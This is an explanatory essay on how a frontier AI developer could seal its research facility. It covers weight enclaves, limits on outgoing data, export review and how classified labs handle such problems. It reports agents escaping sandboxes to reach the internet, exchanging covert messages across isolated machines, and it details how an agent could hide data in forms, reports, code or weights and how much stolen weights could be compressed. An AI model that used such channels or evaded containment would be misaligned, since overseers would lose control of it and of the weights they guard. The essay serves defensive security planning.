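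Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for 2026. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute this year, about triple its 2025 budget, but that figure includes compute for serving customers. Some of the industry's compute is also in other companies' buildings. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. To air-gap rented compute, a tenant would need a landlord willing to hand over a whole building and rebuild its security.

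The agents need compute beyond what their experiments use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices customers pay. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that researchers' use has recently doubled about every month. If the median followed that trend, $600 in mid-August would have become $4,800 by mid-November. Any agent that runs on the frontier model needs its weights, so the compute for these agents has to sit next to the weights.

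### Training a small model from scratch

Suppose an agent has an idea for a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. It tests the idea on a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A GPU that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 111 hours to complete the run, so 64 of them would take about an hour and three-quarters. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the range Denain and Wu assume, the run costs between $170 and $330.

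The run starts from randomly initialized weights. It needs perhaps 100 kilobytes of code and job settings, plus about 80 gigabytes of tokens that the facility already stores. It produces a few megabytes of logs and a two-gigabyte model much weaker than models anyone can download. The frontier model only writes the script, so the GPUs could in principle be anywhere.

The idea behind a training experiment may still be worth stealing. A thief who copied the script and the log would learn exactly what the idea is and whether it works, which is more than they would learn from the finished model.

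### Fine-tuning the frontier model

Suppose the agent is testing whether training on a new set of examples makes the frontier model better at finding its own mistakes. The model has a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Each training step uses all of them, because the GPUs pass a batch of examples forward through every layer, then work backward to calculate a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change.

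The gradient takes up another two terabytes, as much as the weights. A common optimiser keeps three more numbers for each parameter, at four bytes each, which adds 12 terabytes. The total is 16 terabytes, enough to fill more than 80 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each before they process any examples. The new examples might come to a billion tokens, or four gigabytes. Moving them to where the weights are stored is far easier than moving two terabytes of weights, and for a developer worried about theft, sending the weights elsewhere isn't an option.

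This experiment should also stay where the weights are because its output needs the same protection as the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly and saves them as a new checkpoint, a stored copy of the model. Anyone who takes that checkpoint has a frontier model, possibly a better one than the original. The checkpoint needs protection even if the experiment failed and nobody plans to use the result. A hundred fine-tuning experiments can leave a hundred copies of a model the developer wanted to keep in one place, so the facility should delete the failed ones promptly.

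Some methods train only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. This training still has to happen where the main model is kept, because the GPUs have to run the whole model. The add-on file isn't safe to let out either. An add-on with half a per cent as many parameters as the main model takes up ten gigabytes. It is useless to anyone who lacks the main model, but nobody can read ten gigabytes of numbers and confirm that they aren't a compressed piece of the frontier weights.

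### The cases in between

Many experiments use the frontier model without changing it, and a few start without it but end up just as sensitive.

| Experiment | What it needs from the frontier model | Where it can run | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model from scratch | A script | Experiment cluster | A weak model and a log |
| Fine-tuning an open model | A script | Experiment cluster | A variant of a public model |
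| Training a small model on the frontier model's answers | Gigabytes of text | Experiment cluster, if it is also sealed | A model with some of the frontier model's skill |
| Scoring another model's work | A few numbers per answer | Judge beside the weights, the rest in the cluster | Scores |
| Studying the frontier model's internal activity | The weights | Beside the weights | Findings, charts and very large data files |
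| Fine-tuning the frontier model | The weights | Beside the weights | New frontier weights |
| Full-scale training of the next model | Perhaps only a script | Where frontier weights may be stored | New frontier weights |

Research on a model's internal activity is best done where the weights are kept, partly because it produces so much data. If one layer represents each token with 16,000 numbers at two bytes each, recording that layer for ten million tokens takes up 320 gigabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for the text itself.

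Starting the full-scale run in the protected area is safer than starting it in the experiment cluster. Its weights are random at first, like those of the small experiment, but at some point during training they become what a state would most want to steal. A developer could start the run in the experiment cluster and move it when its scores reach some threshold, but staff would then have to find and erase every earlier checkpoint, and a late decision would leave the new model exposed.

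There is no public count of how much research compute falls in each row. The share that involves existing frontier weights has probably grown, because developers now get much of their progress from further training models they already have. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from this further training.

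A change at OpenAI in August gives a rough idea of the split. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, OpenAI reports, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures are enough to work out the starting shares. If Astra-class work had A GPUs and everything else had B, then

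0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class work had about a quarter of the total.

That quarter may be low for a normal week, because July's restrictions had already cut Astra's share. The figures also leave out most other kinds of research. Still, they are encouraging for anyone planning a protected area, because researchers evidently found other uses for most of the freed GPUs within a week. GPU counts can't show whether the substitute experiments taught them as much.

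### Three places to put the cluster

The simplest layout puts the weights, the agents and the experiment cluster on one network in one sealed facility, much as a weapons laboratory keeps a classified supercomputer and its users inside the same secure site. An agent can launch any experiment immediately, and no information about it leaves the facility.

This layout is vulnerable from the inside, because agents write code that nobody has read and it runs on the same network as the weights. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference (running a trained model) in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code, so the company had evidently been running frontier weights in the same clusters as research jobs. If a hostile package copies the weights to an experiment machine, it still needs a way to get them out of the building, but it can wait months for one.

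The developer can add an inner wall and keep the weights in a weight enclave, with the experiment cluster on the larger sealed network around it. The small optimiser experiment would then go like this:

1. A control program on the larger network sends the latest results to the model in the enclave.
2. The model works out what to try next and writes a script.
3. The script crosses out of the enclave as text, and the control program submits it to the experiment cluster.
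4. The cluster trains the small model, keeps its checkpoint and passes the log to the control program, which begins again at the first step.

The enclave's outer wall needs to let out only text. Someone who takes over the experiment cluster can copy small models and research ideas, but can't reach the frontier weights as long as the exit from the enclave is narrow and the software guarding it is secure.

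A third possibility is to leave the experiment cluster outside the sealed facility, where it could use rented GPUs and install packages straight from the internet. But if jobs go out and logs come back automatically, the facility has a live connection to the outside. OpenAI has a similar problem, since it still needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程浅, 2026).

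Having people carry each job out through export review and the log back in through the import station preserves the air gap but makes research much slower. With a day's wait for each round, a series of 100 experiments like FML-bench's would take more than three months instead of about three days. Sending experiments in batches reduces the delay when they don't depend on one another.

The volume of code leaving the facility is also a problem. Ten thousand experiments a day, at 100 kilobytes of code each, add up to 30 gigabytes a month, and RAND's SL5 limit for everything that leaves the facility is 50 gigabytes a month. Each script also reveals the idea behind the experiment to anyone monitoring the outside cluster.

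| What moves | One sealed facility | Weight enclave in a larger sealed network | Cluster outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and job settings | Stay on one network | Leave the enclave as text; stay inside the outer seal | Leave the facility for every experiment |
| Logs and scores | Stay on one network | Enter the enclave freely; short summaries of enclave jobs come out | Come in through the import station |
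| Small-model checkpoints | Stay on one network | Stay in the experiment cluster | Stay outside unless an agent needs one |
| Frontier checkpoints | Share a network with untested code | Stay in the enclave | Stay in the facility |
| What a thief in the experiment cluster can reach | Possibly everything | Ideas and small models | Ideas and small models, perhaps from abroad |

The enclave layout is the best of the three for research that a developer wants to keep secret. The outside cluster is fine for reproducing published papers, comparing open models or testing on live websites. A weaker model can run those experiments without any link to the sealed facility, and staff can import the results like any other outside data.

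### What the SL5 standard would require

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues adopts the enclave layout. Its SL5 Network has no connection to outside networks and covers training, research and internal use of the models. Weight enclaves within this network hold every system that works directly on the protected models, including the systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Experiments designed by the models run outside the enclaves, on the same network.

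The experiment cluster doesn't have to be next to the enclave, because the larger network can span several sites, such as data centres in different states and an office in San Francisco. Links between sites pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Every site has to meet the same physical rules, and an ordinary rented GPU hall would meet almost none of them. The rules draw on the US intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms and include interlocking doors, shielding against radio leaks and a ban on wireless devices. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

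An enclave must stay within one physical facility and may not connect directly to another enclave over a network. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own room or racks. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can flow out, and anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, even if encrypted, has to run through a hardened or alarmed conduit.

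In the experiment cluster, agents can run scripts that no person has fully reviewed, as long as each script runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The enclave runs only tested and cryptographically signed code, and the draft bans interactive coding environments there. The optimiser experiment can start seconds after the agent writes it, while the fine-tuning experiment has to wait for testing and a signature. An agent can shorten that wait by first debugging its fine-tuning script on an open model in the experiment cluster, but some bugs appear only at full scale, and each of those will require another round of testing.

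The enclave also needs more secure chips than the experiment cluster. Its GPUs should protect their memory even from an attacker who controls their host computer. Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs they reviewed exclude physical attacks from their threat models. This is a good reason to keep the enclave no larger than necessary and use ordinary GPUs in the experiment cluster.

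The draft recognises misaligned models as a form of insider threat but leaves measures specifically against them to later versions, which is a notable gap for automated research.

### How narrow the exit can be

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are much larger than the text agents need to send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses limits of this kind. The limit has to make theft impractically slow while still letting the agents do their work, and the draft doesn't yet give a number.

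If 10,000 agents each produce 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, together they send out two megabytes a second, or 173 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled all of that traffic could use it to remove a two-terabyte model in under 12 days.

Compressing the weights would make them faster to steal. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka suggests that a thief could probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter and repair the damage by retraining the model afterwards. The trillion-parameter model would then take up 125 gigabytes, which the thief could copy out in 17 hours. Under RAND's monthly allowance, the theft would take two and a half months, compared with 40 for the uncompressed model.

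Most of what agents write doesn't have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping out the model's reasoning and sending only its conclusions. Any monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of trouble then has to run inside the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, removing it leaves 17 gigabytes a day. Text also compresses well. If compression shrinks the remainder tenfold, the agents need to send 1.7 gigabytes a day, or 20 kilobytes a second.

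| What leaves the enclave | Per day | Time to steal 2 terabytes | Time to steal 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything 10,000 agents write | 173 gigabytes | 12 days | 17 hours |
| Text without the reasoning | 17 gigabytes | 4 months | 7 days |
| The same text, compressed | 1.7 gigabytes | 3 years | 72 days |

Seventy-two days is still uncomfortably short, although the thief would have to block all of the agents' output to use the exit's full capacity, which somebody should notice. The weights would also only have reached the larger sealed network and would still have a second boundary to cross. But the number of agents keeps growing. Three monthly doublings would mean eight times as many, and an exit with enough capacity for all of them would let the compressed weights out in nine days. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary,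 and calls for other controls if that stops being true. A company whose agent use doubles every month could reach that point fairly soon.

The developer can cut the flow further through another of the draft's suggestions, in which the frontier model sends only a high-level plan and a less capable model on the larger network writes the code. A one-page plan might replace a hundred pages of script. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a weaker gateway model writes all the text and the most capable model communicates with it only through a limited number of bits. However, the weaker model will sometimes misread the plan, and an idea can then appear to have failed when the experiment tested something else.

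Limits inside the network also help. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends restricting transfers between internal systems as well as uploads, so that stolen weights can't move quickly from the machine that holds them to one with a better route out of the network.

### Training one model at several sites

Developers that can't find enough power in one place may want to train a single model at several sites. In the usual method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. After every step, the sites combine their gradients so all copies change in the same way.

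For the trillion-parameter model, each site would have to send about two terabytes per step. If a step takes 30 seconds, that requires more than 500 gigabits a second. A single exchange would take about three years through an exit limited to 20 kilobytes a second.

Choosing a different limit can't fix this, because a gradient is about as large as the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers narrow links between groups of chips as a way to prevent large joint training runs, and finds that a link needing ten hours per gradient exchange might be slow enough to discourage them. But a thief could remove the weights over the same link in about ten hours, which is far too fast for a secure facility. So any limit tight enough to protect the weights rules out the usual method by a wide margin.

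The two terabytes of data fit easily on one drive, but a courier might make the trip only once a day. With 30-second steps, each site would take 2,880 steps between exchanges, and the copies would drift apart. Some methods tolerate some drift. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site takes around 500 steps alone before the sites combine their changes. Daily exchanges would mean nearly six times as many steps alone, and the original tests used models thousands of times smaller than this one.

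Reinforcement learning may suit couriers better. Thiergart and colleagues give it as a speculative example, with sites exchanging gradients once a day. Much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which each site can do with its own copy of the weights. The copies would be up to a day old, so the model would learn partly from attempts by a slightly earlier version of itself. A small lag does no serious harm, but nobody has shown that a day's lag is acceptable at frontier scale.

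Each extra site means another enclave to build and another full copy of the weights to guard, along with the drives carried between sites each day. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless as long as the key stays secret, but staff at both ends handle the key and the drive every day. A state that has failed to break into the building may find those staff easier to approach. The draft requires two people to authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of its five clearances.

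Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance network connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. They ask for security analysis of such links and for ways to train without them. If the links prove safe enough, a later version could let enclaves exchange gradients directly, although the sites would also need an exception to the outward limit. Otherwise, the largest model a developer can train by the usual method will depend on how much power and how many suitable GPUs it can bring to a single facility.

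## Deciding what may leave, and who may connect

A facility with only an inward link would be of little use, even if it could import every package and paper its agents needed, because nobody outside could read what they discovered. The agents might find a way to train models with a tenth less compute, but the developer could use the method only inside the facility and couldn't earn money from the resulting models. Other developers also couldn't learn from the facility's safety findings.

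Only a few kinds of things have to leave the facility: findings, code for outside teams, models for release, and security alarms. OpenAI's plans add safety documentation to this list. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write this documentation in structured form before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If outside auditors are to read it, the facility must either release the documents or admit the auditors.

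Many other connections exist mainly for convenience. Staff work from home, login services confirm who they are, and monitoring tools send measurements and logs to a website. Equipment makers connect remotely to diagnose faults, and machines check the time and their software licences over the internet. These connections are normally two-way, so data can enter or leave the facility through any of them.

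### The connections OpenAI kept

OpenAI's offline training environments still have some of these connections. According to 虎嗅网, the company kept them for collecting metrics (such as how busy each machine is), recording logs and managing logins. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) also lists some testing, and reports the company's view that complete isolation isn't currently feasible.

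程浅 reports that when OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, the agents found flaws or bad settings in nearly all of the supporting services, which allowed limited access to the internet.

The test gave the attackers a large head start. 虎嗅网 reports that in one part of it, agents began with full control of the host machine, as if they had already escaped their sandbox and evaded the monitoring. Researchers also gave them source code, settings and documents about known flaws. One user of the forum Hacker News thought that a test of defences should favour the attacker. Another complained that OpenAI had handed over all the tools and was now pretending to be surprised. The first view is more sensible for a facility that guards frontier weights, since a state that had recruited one of the developer's engineers might have the source code too.

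The improvements OpenAI made after the July incident also proved insufficient. On 20 September a misconfigured service gave a model limited internet access, and the company paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

OpenAI has since added monitoring and fixed the flaws its agents found. Kitson reports that OpenAI told the public its monitoring now catches every attempt to get past its security, but that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. The first claim is hard to assess because a company can count only the attempts it eventually learns of.

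Monitoring is also a slow defence against theft. Under OpenAI's August procedure, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. A 10-gigabit connection can carry 2.25 terabytes in that time, slightly more than the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes faster controls from November. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a halt order stops a research job's output within 35 seconds. The same connection could carry 44 gigabytes in that time. Most accidental openings would be far slower, but even a slow one could carry a two-kilobyte description of a training method almost instantly.

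### Running the services inside

A sealed facility can replace every one of these connections, at very different costs.

The facility can run its own login server, which checks each person's smart card and PIN against a local list of permissions. The difficulty is keeping that list current. If the company dismisses an engineer at noon, the engineer's account inside the facility stays open until the server receives the update. The personnel department can send a complete list of current staff through the one-way link every hour, and the server can close the account of anyone who isn't on it.

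The server costs little, but it needs a few administrators. An administrator who can create accounts is an attractive target for a spy, so the facility should require two administrators to approve each new account. OpenAI has been reducing "standing privileges", which are access rights that people or programs hold all the time instead of requesting them for each job. A sealed facility that did the same would need someone in the building at all hours who is authorized to grant temporary access.

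Metrics and logs should stay inside in any case, because a frontier developer can produce petabytes of logs a day, many times what a 10-gigabit link can carry. Storing and displaying them locally takes ordinary software and a lot of disks.

The larger cost is staff to act on the logs. OpenAI's top-priority alerts page its safety, security and research teams. Someone at home can't open a sealed facility's logs and may not be able to get there within 30 minutes, so each team needs a person on site day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,700 of them, so it takes just over five people to fill one seat and 16 to fill three. At $500,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year, which is small compared with a frontier developer's spending on compute. Finding 16 people who understand frontier training and will work nights is probably harder than paying them.

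Monitoring also uses compute inside the facility. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Part of the monitoring system reads the model's internal activity at every token, so that part has to run where the model's weights are.

Some alarms have to reach people outside the facility, such as an off-duty manager. The facility can limit them to 16 fixed codes, so each alarm conveys at most four bits. A code lights up on a panel at the guards' desk, and a guard telephones the manager. No outside program receives the alarm, so none can reply automatically. The manager can send in a halt order through the one-way link. An agent might deliberately set off alarms to signal someone, but each one would also bring staff to see what the agent was doing.

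The time service is the easiest to replace. A login server may reject requests from a machine whose clock is a few minutes wrong, and staff can't reconstruct an incident from logs whose times disagree. Most computers get the time from a server on the internet, but a receiver on the roof can get it from navigation satellites without transmitting anything. Since an attacker with a transmitter can fake the satellite signal, a careful developer would also buy an atomic clock, which costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and drifts by less than a thousandth of a second in a month. Software licences can come from a local licence server, with renewals brought in as files. Some vendors may charge more for this or refuse to offer it, and if they refuse, the developer has to use a different product.

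Repairs cost more because a manufacturer that can't connect remotely needs an approved engineer on site, or an identical machine outside to reproduce the fault on. The facility also needs spare parts. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs about 150 times. At that rate, a cluster of the same size would have about 1,000 such faults a year. New parts can come in at any time, so two months' stock, or about 170 GPUs, should be plenty.

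Staff have to shred broken parts instead of returning them to the manufacturer, because a drive may hold weights and even a GPU board has small chips that keep data when the power is off. The developer may therefore lose a refund or free replacement. If each of the 1,000 faults required a new $30,000 GPU, the loss would be $30 million a year, or about 6 per cent of the price of the cluster's GPUs.

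### Working from rooms inside

Remote access for staff is harder to give up than any of these services. A researcher at home uses a laptop to send commands to the cluster and see the results. Encryption protects the traffic, but an attacker who controls the laptop can see everything the researcher sees and type anything the researcher could.

In a sealed facility, staff have to work in rooms where every terminal belongs to the sealed network, and leave their phones and laptops outside. These rooms can be in a different city from the GPUs, as long as they meet the draft SL5 standard's physical rules.

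An air gap changes a researcher's day. Researchers can't check on a training run from home at night, so they may learn at nine in the morning that it crashed at midnight. Agents can restart most crashed runs, so the lost hours matter mainly when the next step needs a person's approval. Email and the live web are on a different computer in a different room. Three trips a day to that room would take an hour if security takes ten minutes each way. Under the SL5 draft's two-person rule, anyone who wants to work late also needs a colleague to stay.

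Asking people outside for help also gets harder. A researcher who wants to show an outside colleague an error message has to send it through export review, and many will be tempted to memorise it or write it on their hand instead. Export review can't stop people from leaving with ideas in their heads, so the developer can only limit how many people learn each idea and set rules about where they may discuss it.

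Space is another constraint. If 2,000 researchers each spend half their time inside, the facility needs at least 1,000 secure desks. Some staff, including those in other countries and those who fail a background check, could not work inside.

Automated research makes this easier, because many researchers now direct agents more than they write code. A researcher outside could write a page of instructions, send it in through the import station, and receive a short report the next day. That delay would be very frustrating for anyone debugging a training script, but it might be quite tolerable for a researcher who sets a question and lets agents work on it for a day. The people who watch the agents and approve their riskier actions would still have to be inside.

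### A matter of principle or of existing systems

OpenAI kept outside connections for metrics, logs and logins, but all three can run locally, so the obstacle to removing those connections is probably OpenAI's existing systems. The company seems to have thought isolation was possible in principle. The Decoder reports that one of its earlier proposals for protecting weights was that AI systems should be able to operate offline, isolated from untrusted networks.

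Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) describes research infrastructure built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes can work without an outside connection, but a public cloud customer usually relies on the provider's own login, logging and control services, which may run in other buildings and serve other customers. This reliance hints at what makes an air gap difficult, though OpenAI's clusters have surely changed since 2024.

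"Not currently feasible" could still be a fair description of OpenAI's situation. The company would have to rebuild these services while its researchers were using them, and a mistake in a new login system could lock everyone out. A developer designing a new facility can avoid most of that work by choosing local services from the start.

Tests on real websites and rivals' hosted models are a partial exception, because they need a live connection no matter where the developer puts its servers. Better infrastructure can't remove the problem of exporting results, because the people who need them are outside the facility.

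### One result on its way out

The optimiser from the earlier example can serve as a test of export review. It reaches the same score as the standard method with 12 per cent less training data, and a team outside the facility wants to use it for small models.

1. The agent enters the evidence in a form with 12 numbers, such as the size of the model, the amount of data, the number of repeated runs, and the scores with and without the new method. Each field has a permitted range. The form has no space for comments.
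2. A checking program, on a machine that agents can't alter, recalculates the scores from the original logs and rounds them to three digits. It then writes a new file of its own, which leaves behind any odd spacing or hidden fields in the agent's version.
3. A reviewer who knows the subject reads the new file alongside the agent's full explanation, which stays inside. The reviewer checks whether the result is plausible, whether the outside team needs it, and whether it reveals anything else. A second person has to agree.
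4. The program logs the file, its hash, the reason for the export and the names of both reviewers.
5. The file leaves at a fixed hour with the day's other exports, either through a separate outward one-way link or as a printed page. The fixed hour prevents an agent from using the time of an export as a signal.

The outside team also needs a description of the method, which takes about a page of formulas and text. The same two people can read that carefully in half an hour.

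This works because reviewers have few forms to read. If the facility exported a form for each of 10,000 experiments a day, and two people spent ten minutes each on every form, review would take more than 3,300 hours a day, or over 400 full-time reviewers. Reviewing 50 exports a day takes about 17 hours, which two or three reviewers can manage. Nearly all results therefore have to stay inside, where other agents can use them without review.

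An exported file can put the outside team's machines at risk as well as the reviewers'. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, as well as for code that a model has written. The outside team should likewise open the file first on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

### What a reviewer can't see

An agent can smuggle out information by hiding it in choices that look harmless. If a reviewer would accept any of N versions of a file, the agent's choice of version can convey log₂ N bits to anyone who knows the code. A choice between "large" and "big" conveys one bit, and a choice among eight ways of ordering a paragraph conveys three.

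The form leaves very little room for this. The checking program recalculates the scores, but an agent might still influence the last digit of each number by adjusting an experiment's settings. Each of those digits can carry about 3.3 bits, so the 12 numbers on a form can carry about 40 bits, or five bytes. Sending a two-kilobyte description of a training method would take 400 forms, or eight days at 50 exports a day if the agent controlled every form.

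A 1,000-word report can hide more, about 12 bytes if it has one free binary choice in every ten words. A capable language model could probably do better, and at one bit per word it could hide 125 bytes. Having a person or a different model reword the report destroys most codes of this kind, but it doesn't remove a code that depends on the substance, such as which of several true results the agent chose to report.

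The message also needs an outside reader who knows the code. A hostile agent may have no human accomplice, but another copy of the same model, working for customers on the internet, might think of the same code without prior arrangement, though nobody knows how likely that is.

OpenAI's tests suggest that reviewers may not think of every hiding place. Two agents in separate virtual machines, with no network and no file that both could write to, still exchanged messages through the hardware they shared. In most of these tests, 虎嗅网 reports, researchers had given the agents hints about the direction or coding of the messages. The company then added monitoring for the channels it had found. Similarly, reviewers can look for a code they know about, but a clean result doesn't rule out codes they haven't imagined.

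The table gives estimates of how the problem grows with the size of the export, assuming one free choice per line of code and one spare bit in each model weight.

| What leaves | Size | Time for one person to read it | What an agent could hide in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm | 4 bits | Seconds | 4 bits |
| A form with 12 numbers | Under a kilobyte | 10 minutes | 5 bytes |
| A 1,000-word report | 6 kilobytes | Half an hour | 12 to 125 bytes |
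| A program of 100,000 lines | 4 megabytes | 8 weeks | 12 kilobytes |
| A model with a billion parameters | 2 gigabytes | Nobody can | 125 megabytes |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | Nobody can | 125 gigabytes |

### Code and models for release

The eight-week estimate for reviewing a program assumes that a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour and stays alert throughout, which is unlikely. A deliberate security flaw can also look exactly like an honest mistake. Automatic tools can strip out comments, standardise the layout and replace the names the agent chose, which removes many hiding places. They can also test whether the program does what it should, but they can't show that it does nothing else.

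For large programs, it may be better to export a ten-page description and have agents outside rewrite the code from it. This duplicates the work, and the new version may contain errors the original didn't have. But reviewers can read ten pages properly, and agents can write 100,000 lines much faster than a person can check them.

The same approach works for small models. Sending out the training script and a list of the public data, then retraining the model outside, is cheaper and safer than reviewing the model file. Retraining the billion-parameter model from the earlier example costs at most $330. A released model is a long list of numbers, and the last bit of each number usually has so little effect that an agent could hide other data in it. Staff can overwrite those bits by rounding the numbers or adding random noise, but a code that spreads each hidden bit over many numbers might survive.

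Retraining isn't practical for a frontier model. To sell access to one, the developer has to move the weights to the data centres that serve customers, unless it serves them from the sealed facility over a live connection. The weights are far too large for RAND's monthly export limit, so the developer needs a separate procedure for releases. Reviewers can use the file's hash to confirm that it is the unaltered checkpoint the developer tested and approved, and they can check that the encrypted drives go only to the intended site. But they can't check the weights for hidden data, and the 125 gigabytes of spare bits could hold a compressed copy of another trillion-parameter model, perhaps a stronger one that the developer had decided not to release.

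Once a model is released, a thief can choose between attacking the developer's facility and attacking the data centre that serves the model. However well the developer guards the original, the model is only as secure as that data centre. The sealed facility still protects unreleased models, which are usually the ones a rival state would want most.

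## What classified computing has already shown

US nuclear-weapons laboratories have run large computers on classified networks for decades, and some of those networks now also run commercial language models. People on these networks write code, install packages, launch big jobs and get results out, so the laboratories have already had to solve many of the problems a sealed facility would face.

### How El Capitan runs on a classified network

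Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses its El Capitan supercomputer for simulations that help maintain the US nuclear stockpile. The machine has about 44,500 processors, and the laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* gives its speed as 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion calculations a second. In May 2026 it was still the world's most powerful computer on three rankings, according to the laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems*.

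El Capitan began on an unclassified network. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that administrators first got access in June 2024 and that the machine moved to the classified environment in March 2025. Engineers therefore had nine months to find faults while they could still download a fix or show the manufacturer an error message. Tuolumne, a machine of the same design and a tenth of the size, stays on the unclassified side, where programmers can debug code that isn't secret. An AI developer could similarly run a new cluster with an internet connection for some months, disconnect it before bringing in the frontier weights, and keep a smaller cluster of the same design outside the air gap.

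Files and packages now cross the boundary by four routes.

| Route | Direction | Who can use it | Typical time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link | In | Any user with an approved account | 10 to 15 minutes | 1 terabyte of capacity |
| Tape | In | The same users, for very large single transfers | Within 4 hours | 3 terabytes of capacity |
| Package store | In | Everyone, automatically | Copied about every weekday morning | Holds only what someone has already installed outside |
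| Tape | Out | Users with special approval | 1 to 2 hours after review | Text files that two reviewers have passed |

The inward link has grown a lot. An older notice from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory limited files to 10 gigabytes and asked users to send no more than 20 gigabytes at a time. The current manual sets no limit on file size.

The package proxy is the most useful part for an AI developer to study. As Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes it, a researcher who needs a new library runs the ordinary install command on an unclassified machine. The proxy there supplies the library and keeps a copy. Roughly every weekday morning, the laboratory copies the proxy's whole contents to the classified network, where the same install command works. The proxy also handles JavaScript packages and container images.

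With this arrangement, nobody has to predict which packages researchers will need, because the first person to install a package outside adds it to the stock. The proxy stays on the unclassified side, so it doesn't give the classified network a live path to the outside. No request has to leave the classified network either, because researchers remember the package's name when they move from one computer to the other.

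The published procedure has no step in which a person approves each package. The manual for the file-transfer service also makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and worms. The laboratory may run automatic scans that it doesn't describe, but it evidently trusts its users more than the Australian controls for an import station would allow.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory restricts file exports much more tightly than imports. Most users can't send anything out. The others must name the kinds of files they want to move and get approval from a division or department head. Permission to send files out lapses after a year unless the user renews it, while permission to bring them in doesn't expire.

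An authorised user queues a text file and asks a reviewer from their own part of the organisation to check it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells reviewers to reject any file that isn't text and to have a second reviewer confirm each decision. Staff then carry the approved files across on tape, and the system deletes and overwrites the rejected ones. Images and films go through a separate process. The text review is close to the export review that the optimiser result went through, so two-person review can evidently keep up with the results people produce.

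The operating system changes more slowly than the packages. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory issues routine fixes every month, larger component updates every six to nine months, and a new major version every three to five years. It first tests each monthly update on a simulated workload. Livermore keeps the schedule slow partly because programmers don't want to recompile large simulation codes after every update.

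### Commercial models on classified networks

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has gone further with AI. Its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. After a year of open research on subjects such as materials and disease, the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model for researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The researchers use Venado to study how plutonium ages, among other things. OpenAI had released o3 four months before the announcement and GPT-5 three weeks before it.

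Cloud companies also run data centres for classified work. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its first secret region, a group of data centres for secret information, in 2017 and now operates several top-secret regions. In 2026, AWS opened a secret cloud to defence contractors, which have usually had to build their own classified computer rooms. AWS expects this to cut the time needed to set up a classified system from months to days.

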